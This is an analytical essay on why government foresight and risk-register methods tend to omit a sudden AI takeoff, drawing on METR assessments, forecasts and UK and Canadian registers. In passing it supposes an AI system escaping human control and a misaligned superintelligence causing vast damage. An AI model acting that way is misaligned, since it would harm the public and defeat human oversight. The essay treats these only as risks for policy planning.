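The most serious objection to a sudden takeoff is that new algorithms have to be tested, which takes compute. A company could copy its AI researchers overnight but not its chips, so a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how far clever researchers can make up for scarce experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast. With the same shares in the earlier equation and compute fixed, progress accelerates only if 0.55a > b, rather than a > b. The optimistic case of a = 1.2 no longer meets the condition, and its ten doublings take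 about 216 months (18 years) instead of 35 months. With b = 1, the return to effort, a, would have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. This is too harsh as a prediction, because companies keep buying chips, but it shows how much the case for an explosion depends on the assumption that researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a stronger form of the objection, based on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers are added. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion, which nobody has seen. The possibility of an explosion therefore depends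 heavily on the elasticity, and the paper's two ways of fitting data from leading AI companies give opposite answers. Labour can replace compute in the first, but not in the second, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, favours a view between these, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. He also raises the possibility that many good algorithms show their value only in very large training runs, so software progress would gradually stop if the runs stopped growing.

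A cap of that kind would rule out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, since progress would stop accelerating once it reached the higher speed, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out a sudden takeoff. If research ran at five times today's pace and stayed there, two years would contain ten years' worth of progress. Much of the argument about a and b is about whether progress would keep accelerating, but a government with a three-year planning cycle might not notice whether it did.

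Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If AI did half, it would go at most twice as fast. The tasks most likely to be left to people are those that need judgement. Companies train AI heavily with automatic checks, which suit code and mathematics because a program can mark the answer. Few such checks exist for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

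METR tested models on some tasks of this sort for the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In coding, the exponential trend continued. These results describe the public models of November 2026, and models may do better within a year, but for now human judgement still seems to limit the pace.

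Training time also limits how fast a takeoff could be. A new leading model can take months to train. If every generation took three months, a two-year takeoff would have room for only eight of them, however quickly the AI researchers came up with ideas. But better algorithms can shorten training, and some improvements don't need a new model at all. Forethought cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that better prompting, tools and other additions to a finished model were equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency every year. Training time is therefore a good argument against a takeoff lasting a weekend, but a much weaker one against a takeoff lasting eighteen months.

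### Measurements of AI-accelerated research

Until recently, nobody could show that AI sped up research. METR's first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to join the next experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who thought AI helped them most were therefore the most likely to stay away, so the results probably understated the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

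METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one well-defined task, and because it compares two AI models, it can't show how fast either group would have been without AI.

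Other figures come from Anthropic itself. In July, METR (2026) considered what would follow if the company's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. This would not make them eight times as productive, because coding is only part of their job. If they used to spend half their time on it, a standard economic model implies that their overall productivity rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic also estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. The ratings may be generous, but the share has risen steeply. Chan and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that it had been about 1% only months earlier.

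The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

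The public part of METR's case that Anthropic is improving its models faster rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic researchers saw "signs of life".

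Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must have grown for the pace of progress to double. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capabilities improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If the runs grow at the old rate and the overall pace still doubles, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments, and if the two matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current figure at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff, in informal self-reports, put it at about twelve.

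Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers had become far more productive would have good reason to buy them more. Once Tadepalli counts this extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is correct, some of the acceleration came from chips, and a loop that had to run on software alone would be weaker than the headline suggests.

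Progress has also sped up before without any such loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around when companies began to train models to reason at length. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Davidson calls this evidence a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, but thinks it "could still go either way". He splits the loop into three links and revises his view of each separately. Better AI seems to produce much more research labour than he expected. It is only slightly clearer than before whether more labour produces much more total research when compute is limited. The last link, from more research to better AI, looks a bit stronger.

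That caution seems justified, because both the a = 1.2 company and the a = 0.8 company would be speeding up now. While AI takes over a growing share of the work, research effort jumps and progress quickens, whatever the exponents are. Only after AI had taken over nearly all of the work would one company keep accelerating while the other started to slow. The measurements from 2026 are strong evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but much weaker evidence about how far that speedup will go.

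Anthropic's own threshold comes with a similar qualification. The company's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects such progress. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

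### Forecasts and surveys

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific forecasts of a takeoff. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which would still be sudden, or very nearly so.

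Within a week of METR's assessment, the group had moved its dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is roughly superintelligence as defined here. Their estimates that extend recent trends and ignore any further speed-up from automation still point to late 2027 or mid-2028.

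The group names METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so Tadepalli's objection applies to the group's forecast too. The group's model was also too fast in 2025 and too slow in 2026. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures imply for November. The model doesn't err in only one direction, but errors this large are a reason to widen the range of dates.

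Broader surveys of experts usually ask when AI will reach some level, and less often how fast it would progress from there. The best-known exception is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate the chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of that point. The median answer was 20%, a figure Google DeepMind cites in support of preparing for fast growth.

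This estimate is lower than believers in a sudden takeoff would like but far too high for planners to ignore. However, the question's wording makes it hard to apply. The question covers all technology, including drugs and batteries, so someone who expected superintelligence within a month but thought AI would spread slowly through society could reasonably have given a low number. The two years also start very late. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people are past AGI on most definitions, so much of the takeoff could be over by then. The respondents also answered in late 2023, when AI did very little AI research.

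A better question would ask about AI progress itself. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) offers a usable unit. It measures progress from an old model to a new one by how many times more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. If forecasters answered in that unit, any remaining disagreement would be about the same quantity.

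### Plausibility and timing

A sudden takeoff now belongs among the plausible futures on the futures cone. AI already does part of the research that improves it, progress at one leading company seems to have sped up at least partly as a result, and published estimates of the returns to this research are consistent with further acceleration. Limited compute may stop this feedback loop early, but the strength of that limit is uncertain, so it doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff.

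The evidence is much less useful for predicting dates. The equation measures months from the day when AI takes over its own research, but it can't be used to predict when that day will come. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project thought smarter-than-human AI would probably arrive within 1 to 10 years. Its later forecasts are narrower, but they rely heavily on evidence from a single company's last twelve months.

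The companies hold most of the data that would narrow the range. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when unreleased models are included. A foresight team that scans journals and news for signs of change would have been looking at the public models.

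## How scenario building loses a sudden takeoff

A foresight team can leave out a sudden takeoff without deciding to. The people who scan for emerging developments may miss it, or they may report it to colleagues whose scenario axes don't cover it. It may also fail a plausibility test before anyone starts writing the scenario.

### Scanning

Scanners rely heavily on trend analysis, which extends years of past measurements into the future. The Government Office for Science included charts of the size of AI systems since 1995 and global investment in AI since 2013 in its first set of AI scenarios. If those trends continue, AI systems will become larger and more expensive. Neither chart shows how much AI research is done by AI, which matters most for a takeoff.

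Measures of ability have a different weakness. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then score close to the maximum, and their scores no longer reflect further improvement. CFG met this problem when it quantified its own takeoff scenario using a METR test of AI research skill, on which 1 stands for a strong reference solution. It expected scores to saturate before about 1.7, so the test might show that a takeoff had begun, but not how far it had gone.

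When a change is too new to have a trend line, scanners look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of change, such as a laboratory result that nobody has yet repeated. The business strategist Igor Ansoff popularised the idea in the 1970s. He advised companies to respond in stages, starting with cheap steps such as closer monitoring while the information was still vague, because a company that waited for clear evidence might run out of time to act on it.

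This works well for changes that leave public traces for years, as a new drug does in patents and clinical trials. The loop behind a takeoff leaves few such traces because it runs inside a handful of companies. The clearest sign of a coming takeoff is a discovery that greatly speeds up AI research, which is also what a company would most want to hide from its rivals. Anthropic, for example, described the aim of its redactions from METR's November assessment as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

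The signals that do become public arrive late. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that models from 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who followed only general news might have first heard of the acceleration that day, from articles like Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This sixteen-week delay would be nearly half of an eight-month takeoff. Earlier access might not have settled the matter, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant.

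Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of a discontinuity. They recommend monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extend it. As a trigger, they suggest that planners would have to revise any scenario that assumed slow progress if AI came to automate more than half of AI research. But they think the companies are best placed to track this, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is the closest available number, and a foresight office has to trust the company's report of it.

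### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

Secrecy can't explain why the first British set of scenarios omits a sudden takeoff, because the team had come across the possibility. The Government Office for Science consulted over 70 experts for the scenarios and a companion paper on AI risks, and it started with a list of 27 uncertainties, one of which was self-improvement. The evidence chapter mentions that some experts saw AI that edits its own code as a possible path to an intelligence explosion.

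The team then grouped the 27 into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. Self-improvement became part of capability. For each uncertainty, the team drew an axis between two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030.

The scenarios stopped accounting for speed at this point. The office had defined the capability uncertainty partly by how quickly AI's abilities would increase, but an axis between two states of the world in 2030 can only show how capable AI is that year. A world where AI improved steadily for six years would get the same score as one where it made all the same progress in the last six months.

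The team combined the axes using a version of general morphological analysis, a method for problems with too many interacting parts to capture in a formula. The analyst lists the parts, gives each a few possible states and considers every combination. Five axes with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The analyst can check outcomes in pairs instead of judging each combination as a whole. There are 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes, and each pair that the team rejects as incoherent rules out eight combinations. These checks left 13 combinations, and a vote among experts helped the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough.

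Sixteen of the 32 combinations had the highest level of AI capability, which was "Initial AGI". No combination included superintelligence, so neither the checks nor the vote could restore it. It appeared only as a wild card, outside the scenarios.

In its 2026 set, the Government Office for Science says readers should interpret the ends of its axes relative to the current state of AI and the time horizon, not as absolute limits. This is reasonable, because a scale that ran to the physical limits of computing would compress the differences ministers care about into a small range at the bottom. But a relative scale also makes the most extreme future in the set depend on what looked extreme when the team drew the scale. In 2026 the office kept its method but raised the top of the scale, and produced the Take-Off scenario. The evidence had also changed, so the higher scale may not be the only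 cause, but the method can produce such a scenario once the scale allows it.

When the experts in the first exercise considered what would fit best with high capability, they named controlled access, poor safety and low global cooperation. None of the five published scenarios has all of these. Unpredictable Advanced AI has open access, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scores 4 out of 5 for safety. A later step, either the checks or the vote, seems to have removed the combination implied by the experts' pairwise judgements. That combination appeared in 2026 in the Take-Off scenario.

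Consistency checks also favour scenarios in which society has had time to adjust to the technology. A team that checks whether very capable AI is compatible with low use will tend to conclude that it isn't, since people normally adopt things that work. That is probably right over ten years, but in the first months of a sudden takeoff, one company might have superintelligence while most offices were still using last year's software. The Government Office for Science concedes in the 2026 set that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but its scenarios generally assume that capability drives adoption. The first set handled this better, because Unpredictable Advanced AI combined a score of 5 for capability with a 2 for use.

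All this combining produces an end state but no sequence of events leading to it. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, makes the same criticism of earlier automated methods. The British team added events afterwards, partly by listing turning points in 2025 for each scenario. But if a takeoff began in 2029, the most important turning points might come only months before the scenario ends.

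The team could still imagine abrupt change. In the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers make a breakthrough in the late 2020s that surprises many people. The big companies need a few weeks to catch up, which is long enough for serious harm. The change is sudden, but it goes no further than the top of the team's scale.

### Two axes or nine

A two-by-two matrix leaves even less room for a takeoff. There is a good chance that neither of its two axes measures AI's capability, and then a takeoff has no natural place in any of the four scenarios. If one axis does measure capability, each end of it covers two scenarios, so a takeoff at the far end would fill half of the set. A team that thinks a takeoff unlikely will be reluctant to give it that much space, and the easy solution is to move the end point closer to today's capability.

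CFG chose morphological analysis to handle more than two dimensions. It began with 25 parameters that could affect major policy decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. Each was a yes-or-no statement about the world, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations.

| Step | First British set | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 27 uncertainties | 25 parameters |
| Kept | 5 axes | 9 yes-or-no parameters |
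| Combinations | 32 | 512 |
| After checks and grouping | 13 | About 10 |
| Published | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios, with alternative endings |
| Self-improving AI | Part of the top end of one axis | A parameter of its own |
| Takeoff | Wild card | Full scenario |

CFG dropped a parameter called "discontinuous take-off" because its main effect was to make misalignment more likely. The parameter meant that a leading developer went from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. But CFG kept "automated AI R&D", meaning AI agents that could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A sudden takeoff could therefore still appear as a consequence of automated R&D when CFG drafted its scenarios year by year.

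The British team had treated self-improvement as a capability AI might have in 2030, while CFG treated it as a process that could already have changed what AI was by then. That difference probably did more to keep a sudden takeoff in CFG's scenarios than the four extra parameters did.

CFG's other choices show how much scenario building depends on judgement. It ruled out combinations with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, which removed a quarter of the 512. It also left out combinations with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, not because it thought them unlikely but because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers. A team with other priorities could have left out a sudden takeoff for the same reason.

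### What counts as plausible

Both teams removed combinations they thought implausible, and the British team also used plausibility to set the ends of its axes. Foresight practitioners usually distinguish plausibility from probability. The probabilities of rival futures have to add up to 100%, so a team that gives a takeoff 10% has to take those ten points from other futures. Judgments of plausibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds support for using plausibility in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured uncertainty by how surprised a person would be if something happened. Someone might be unsurprised by any of several incompatible outcomes, so adding another outcome to the list doesn't make the others less plausible. On this view, a group should find it easier to accept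 a sudden takeoff as plausible than to agree on its probability.

Practitioners don't all distinguish plausibility from probability. Crawford notes three main approaches to scenarios, based on plausibility, preference and probability. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes a persistent controversy between people who tell managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely and people who assign probabilities that openly include imagination and expert judgement. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, hope to dissolve some of the field's old distinctions, though they call their findings tentative. This matters for a sudden takeoff because a team that rejects it as implausible may only mean that it is improbable.

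Even a team that avoids probabilities has to decide what makes a scenario plausible. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) requires enough evidence to consider the scenario "occurrable". In the first British set, a scenario qualified if the experts generally felt it could happen. Requiring evidence is better because anyone can ask to see it, while a feeling tends to end the discussion. But evidence about an unprecedented event is scarce at first, so a takeoff might not meet the standard until it was very close.

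*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on AI scenarios in security planning, proposes a stricter test, a "minimal rewrite of the future". Under this test, scenarios should avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as a singularity in the near future or machine-learning approaches that don't yet exist. The rule protects planners from fantasy, a real danger when governments commission fiction, but it also excludes a sudden takeoff whatever the evidence. A team that followed it in 2020 could not have assumed the reasoning models that companies began to train about four years later. Montgomery and Nelson warn that planners accept or reject scenarios by how well they fit preconceptions, and a rule in favour of small changes formalises that habit.

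### How agreement removes a minority view

Scenario builders also have to combine the judgements of a whole group. The classic procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. An organiser sends back a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and everyone may revise. After a few rounds, the answers normally converge. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with senior colleagues, but the summary can still hide minority views.

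Suppose that 16 of 20 experts put the chance of a sudden takeoff by 2035 at 4%, and the other four put it at 40%. The median is 4%, as it would be without those four, and the middle half of the answers are all 4% too. The mean is about 11%, but few readers would guess from it that the experts are split into two camps. In the second round, two of the four see how isolated they are and lower their estimates to 10%, so the organiser can report growing agreement even though nobody has offered a new argument.

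If the organiser asks instead whether a takeoff is plausible, and requires 70% of the group to accept it, the four again fall short. They may be the only members who have worked at an AI company, or they may be cranks, but the count is the same either way. Organisers can reduce the damage by asking people with outlying answers for their reasons and sharing them, but this helps only if the final report includes those reasons.

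Real experts can disagree widely for a long time. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-term questions) still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. They also cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Live Science reported that AI solved one in September 2026. One result can't show which group was better calibrated, but a planner who saw only the median would not have known that so many experts thought it very likely. Sarma and colleagues conclude that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

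CFG borrowed from Delphi but handled disagreement differently. It collected written comments from 20 experts, none of them directly from industry, and also held open discussions. When some experts doubted that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, CFG kept both possibilities as separate endings. Its panel included Tom Davidson, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have all published forecasts or models of a takeoff. Such a panel was unlikely to reject the scenario. That is also a bias, though it is more useful for finding extreme futures than for judging how likely they are.

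### Futures studies has room for transformation

Academic futures studies has long included worlds transformed by machines, so the omission comes from how teams apply scenario methods, not from foresight itself. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) sorts a large collection of images of the future into four generic kinds: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In transformation, technology, especially robotics and AI, changes humanity into a new "posthuman" form. In an example from a class on space exploration, artificially intelligent beings do almost all the work, and people are one intelligence among many.

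Dator insists that every exercise include at least one future of each kind, because clients would otherwise drop some of them. Almost all official statements about the future assume continued growth, and for most of Dator's career people did not want to think about collapse. Dator contrasts these four kinds with sets in which every scenario varies the same few factors, and the first British set, with its five sliders, looks more like one of those.

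The exercise also reverses the usual order by having people explore a future before they judge how probable it is. Organisers place them in that future, tell them to suspend their disbelief and have them work out what life there would be like. For a project on Hawaii in 2050, organisers led more than 500 residents through rooms furnished as different futures, for 45 minutes at a time. When plausibility is tested first, a takeoff that fails the test is never explored in this way.

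Dator also holds that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. That is hard to defend as a forecast, but it is useful as a rule to stop planners neglecting any of them. More conventional planners have written scenarios about sudden breaks too. *Polyscene* describes a planning group whose scenarios ranged from producer states restricting the supply of oil to no crisis at all. It also reports mixed evidence on whether scenario planning protects people from tunnel vision and anchoring.

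Dator's archetype, however, doesn't specify how fast the transformation happens. One that took fifty years and one that took eighteen months would both qualify, and the default horizon of 20 to 50 years makes the slower one easier to picture. A team that used the four archetypes would be sure to consider a transformed world but would still have to decide how long the change took.

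## How likelihood scores and risk registers treat a sudden takeoff

A takeoff scenario that is kept during scenario building still has to compete with floods, pandemics and cyber-attacks for officials' time and money. Officials usually set priorities by scoring each risk for likelihood and impact. A sudden takeoff would rank low on some scales, even if everyone agreed that it would be a disaster, and surprisingly high on others, provided that somebody had entered it in the risk register.

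### Averages and caps

Policy Horizons Canada ranked its 35 disruptions by survey. About 500 foresight experts, colleagues and other stakeholders rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and estimated when it could happen, from one year away to more than ten. The office plotted the averages on a map whose axes start at 2, because every disruption averaged above 2 on both measures.

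A takeoff wasn't on the list, so nobody knows how respondents would have rated it. Suppose 15% had rated its likelihood 5 and the other 85% had rated it 1. The average would be 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.6, lower than every listed disruption and too low to appear on the map. Suppose also that every respondent had given it the maximum impact rating. The table compares this takeoff with an ordinary disruption that averages 3.5 for both likelihood and impact. The chances and losses in the last three rows are invented.

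| Measure | Sudden takeoff | Ordinary disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood score | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Average impact score | 5 | 3.5 |
| Scores added | 6.6 | 7 |
| Scores multiplied | 8 | 12.25 |
| Chance | 8.35% | 50% |
| Loss if it happens | $10 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | $835 billion | $10 billion |

The takeoff ranks below the ordinary disruption whether the office adds or multiplies the scores, because impact is capped at 5. To tie, the takeoff would need an impact score of 5.4 under addition or about 7.7 under multiplication. A respondent who thinks a takeoff would do 500 times as much damage as the ordinary disruption can score its impact only 1.5 points higher. Since the takeoff already has the maximum impact score, it can rise only if more respondents think it likely. The share who rate its likelihood 5 would have to increase from 15% to 25%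 for a tie under addition, and to about 36% under multiplication.

The ranking reverses on an open scale. If a rating of 5 means a 50% chance and a rating of 1 means 1%, the group's average chance of a takeoff is 8.35%, nearly all of it from the minority. If a takeoff would cause a loss of $10 trillion, its expected loss is more than 80 times that of the ordinary disruption, and the takeoff would still rank higher at any chance above 0.1%.

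An open scale has the opposite fault, because anyone can push a favourite scenario to the top by naming a larger loss. It also counts only the losses from a takeoff, though there might be large benefits. But the example shows that a low rank on a capped scale is a poor guide to whether a risk deserves attention.

Similarly, world war ranked first for impact on the Canadian list but missed the top ten for likelihood and impact combined. The AI entry, which describes widespread use and not superintelligence, missed the top ten for impact but ranked tenth for likelihood and sixth for the two combined.

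Averaging also distorts the dates. If half the respondents expect something in two years and half in ten, the average is six, which nobody chose. Every disruption on the Canadian list had an average date more than two years away and less than ten, though respondents could pick either two or ten. The AI entry averaged six years, which could reflect broad agreement or a wide split.

### How the UK scores a risk

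The scales in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) avoid some of these problems by attaching numbers to each score. In the Canadian survey, 1 meant only "low", so one person's 1 could be another person's 3.

| Score | Chance of happening at least once in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
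| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Assessors score seven dimensions of harm, including deaths, cost, essential services, security and the environment, and combine them into one impact score. They judge likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious risks such as terrorism. The Cabinet Office explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly.

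A sudden takeoff could score high on these scales. Suppose an assessor put the chance of a takeoff within five years at 20%, and the chance that it would then end in catastrophe at 30%. The combined chance would be 6%, so the scenario would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as a pandemic in the 2026 register. A sceptic who put the combined chance at 0.5% would still score its likelihood at 2. The 2025 register includes an accident involving a large passenger vessel, with a likelihood below 0.2%, so a low probability alone is no reason to leave a takeoff out.

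The impact scale also has a low cap. Each band for deaths is about five times as wide as the last, up to the top score of 5, which covers anything above 1,000. If the bands continued at the same rate, the death of everyone in the country would score 11, but it scores 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people. This is more reasonable for emergency planning than it may seem, since anything that kills more than 1,000 people already gets the top score. But when several risks score 5 for impact, only their likelihood scores can rank them.

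Neither score measures warning time, which is how many weeks officials would have between the first clear sign and the last point at which a decision could help. Assessors consider only the scope, scale and duration of the harm. For a takeoff of a few months, warning time might matter more than either score.

The five-year period also excludes a takeoff that begins in year six. Since 2025, officials have been able to update the underlying assessment whenever the evidence changes, so they could add a takeoff to the register as it came closer, provided that someone noticed in time. Without these updates, the exclusion would be a serious flaw.

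### What counts as a reasonable worst case

A reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely variations of a risk, but the register doesn't give a percentage for "highly unlikely" in this context. It includes a yardstick that intelligence analysts use, on which the phrase means a chance of 5–25%, but applying that here would rule out officials' own pandemic scenario. They kept that scenario, so the cut-off must be a matter of judgement.

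That judgement could remove a takeoff even from an entry about AI. Suppose a department proposed a risk called "loss of control of an AI system", and its experts considered two versions. One is a 10% chance that an AI agent disrupts payments, costing £20 billion. The other is a 1% chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes £10 trillion of damage. The experts might well keep the payments failure as the worst reasonable case, even though the superintelligence version accounts for £100 billion of the £102 billion in expected losses.

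The rule is meant to keep planning proportionate, since without it any entry could be extended to the collapse of civilisation. The UK has also loosened it. Before 2023 the register based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, but after Covid-19 the government began to use several different scenarios for some risks. An AI entry could do the same, with the payments failure as one scenario and the superintelligence as another.

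### Where AI stands in the UK system

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported, but not as a scored risk. None of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition is about AI itself. The UK government divides risks into acute ones, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

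A sudden takeoff fits neither the chronic nor the acute category well. It could build over years of steady progress, as a chronic risk does, and then require emergency decisions within months. Its length doesn't make it chronic, since the register treats a pandemic as acute even though it can strain hospitals for several years.

The classification matters because chronic risks get no scores. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them and explains that probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic and enduring risks. Each entry describes the current evidence, some vulnerabilities and possible future developments.

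The AI entry focuses on the most capable models. It says that rapid advances could outpace safety measures and that the computing power used to train AI is doubling every three to four months, which is an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. Yet the futures it describes are more disinformation, easier access for criminals, job losses and an arms race between countries. It does not mention AI that escapes human control, improves itself or becomes more capable than people.

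The team must have known about the scenario it left out. The Government Office for Science helped develop the method, and three months earlier it had published the AI scenarios that listed an intelligence explosion as a wild card. The team also used existing government scenarios to write the sections on the future. It may have thought that a wild card didn't belong in a short entry on long-term trends, which would be a reasonable editorial decision if the national system covered the scenario elsewhere.

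The workshop advice in the analysis may also steer people away from a takeoff. The analysis advises groups not to reject any idea as too improbable at the start, but it also warns against overly utopian or dystopian discussion because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad, as the present is. This advice is sensible for most subjects, but a takeoff would make the future very unlike the present, and a facilitator who followed the advice could easily talk a group out of considering one.

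In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Jarvis added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI Risk Register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. But as far as public documents show, the national matrix has no entry that lets officials compare the risk of losing control with that of a pandemic or a power cut.

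A second question was about the mechanisms that coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. In its reply (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), the science department cited the AI Security Institute's research and up to £27 million for alignment work, but named no coordinating mechanism or contingency plan. Research may make a loss of control less likely, but it is not a plan that a transport official could follow during one.

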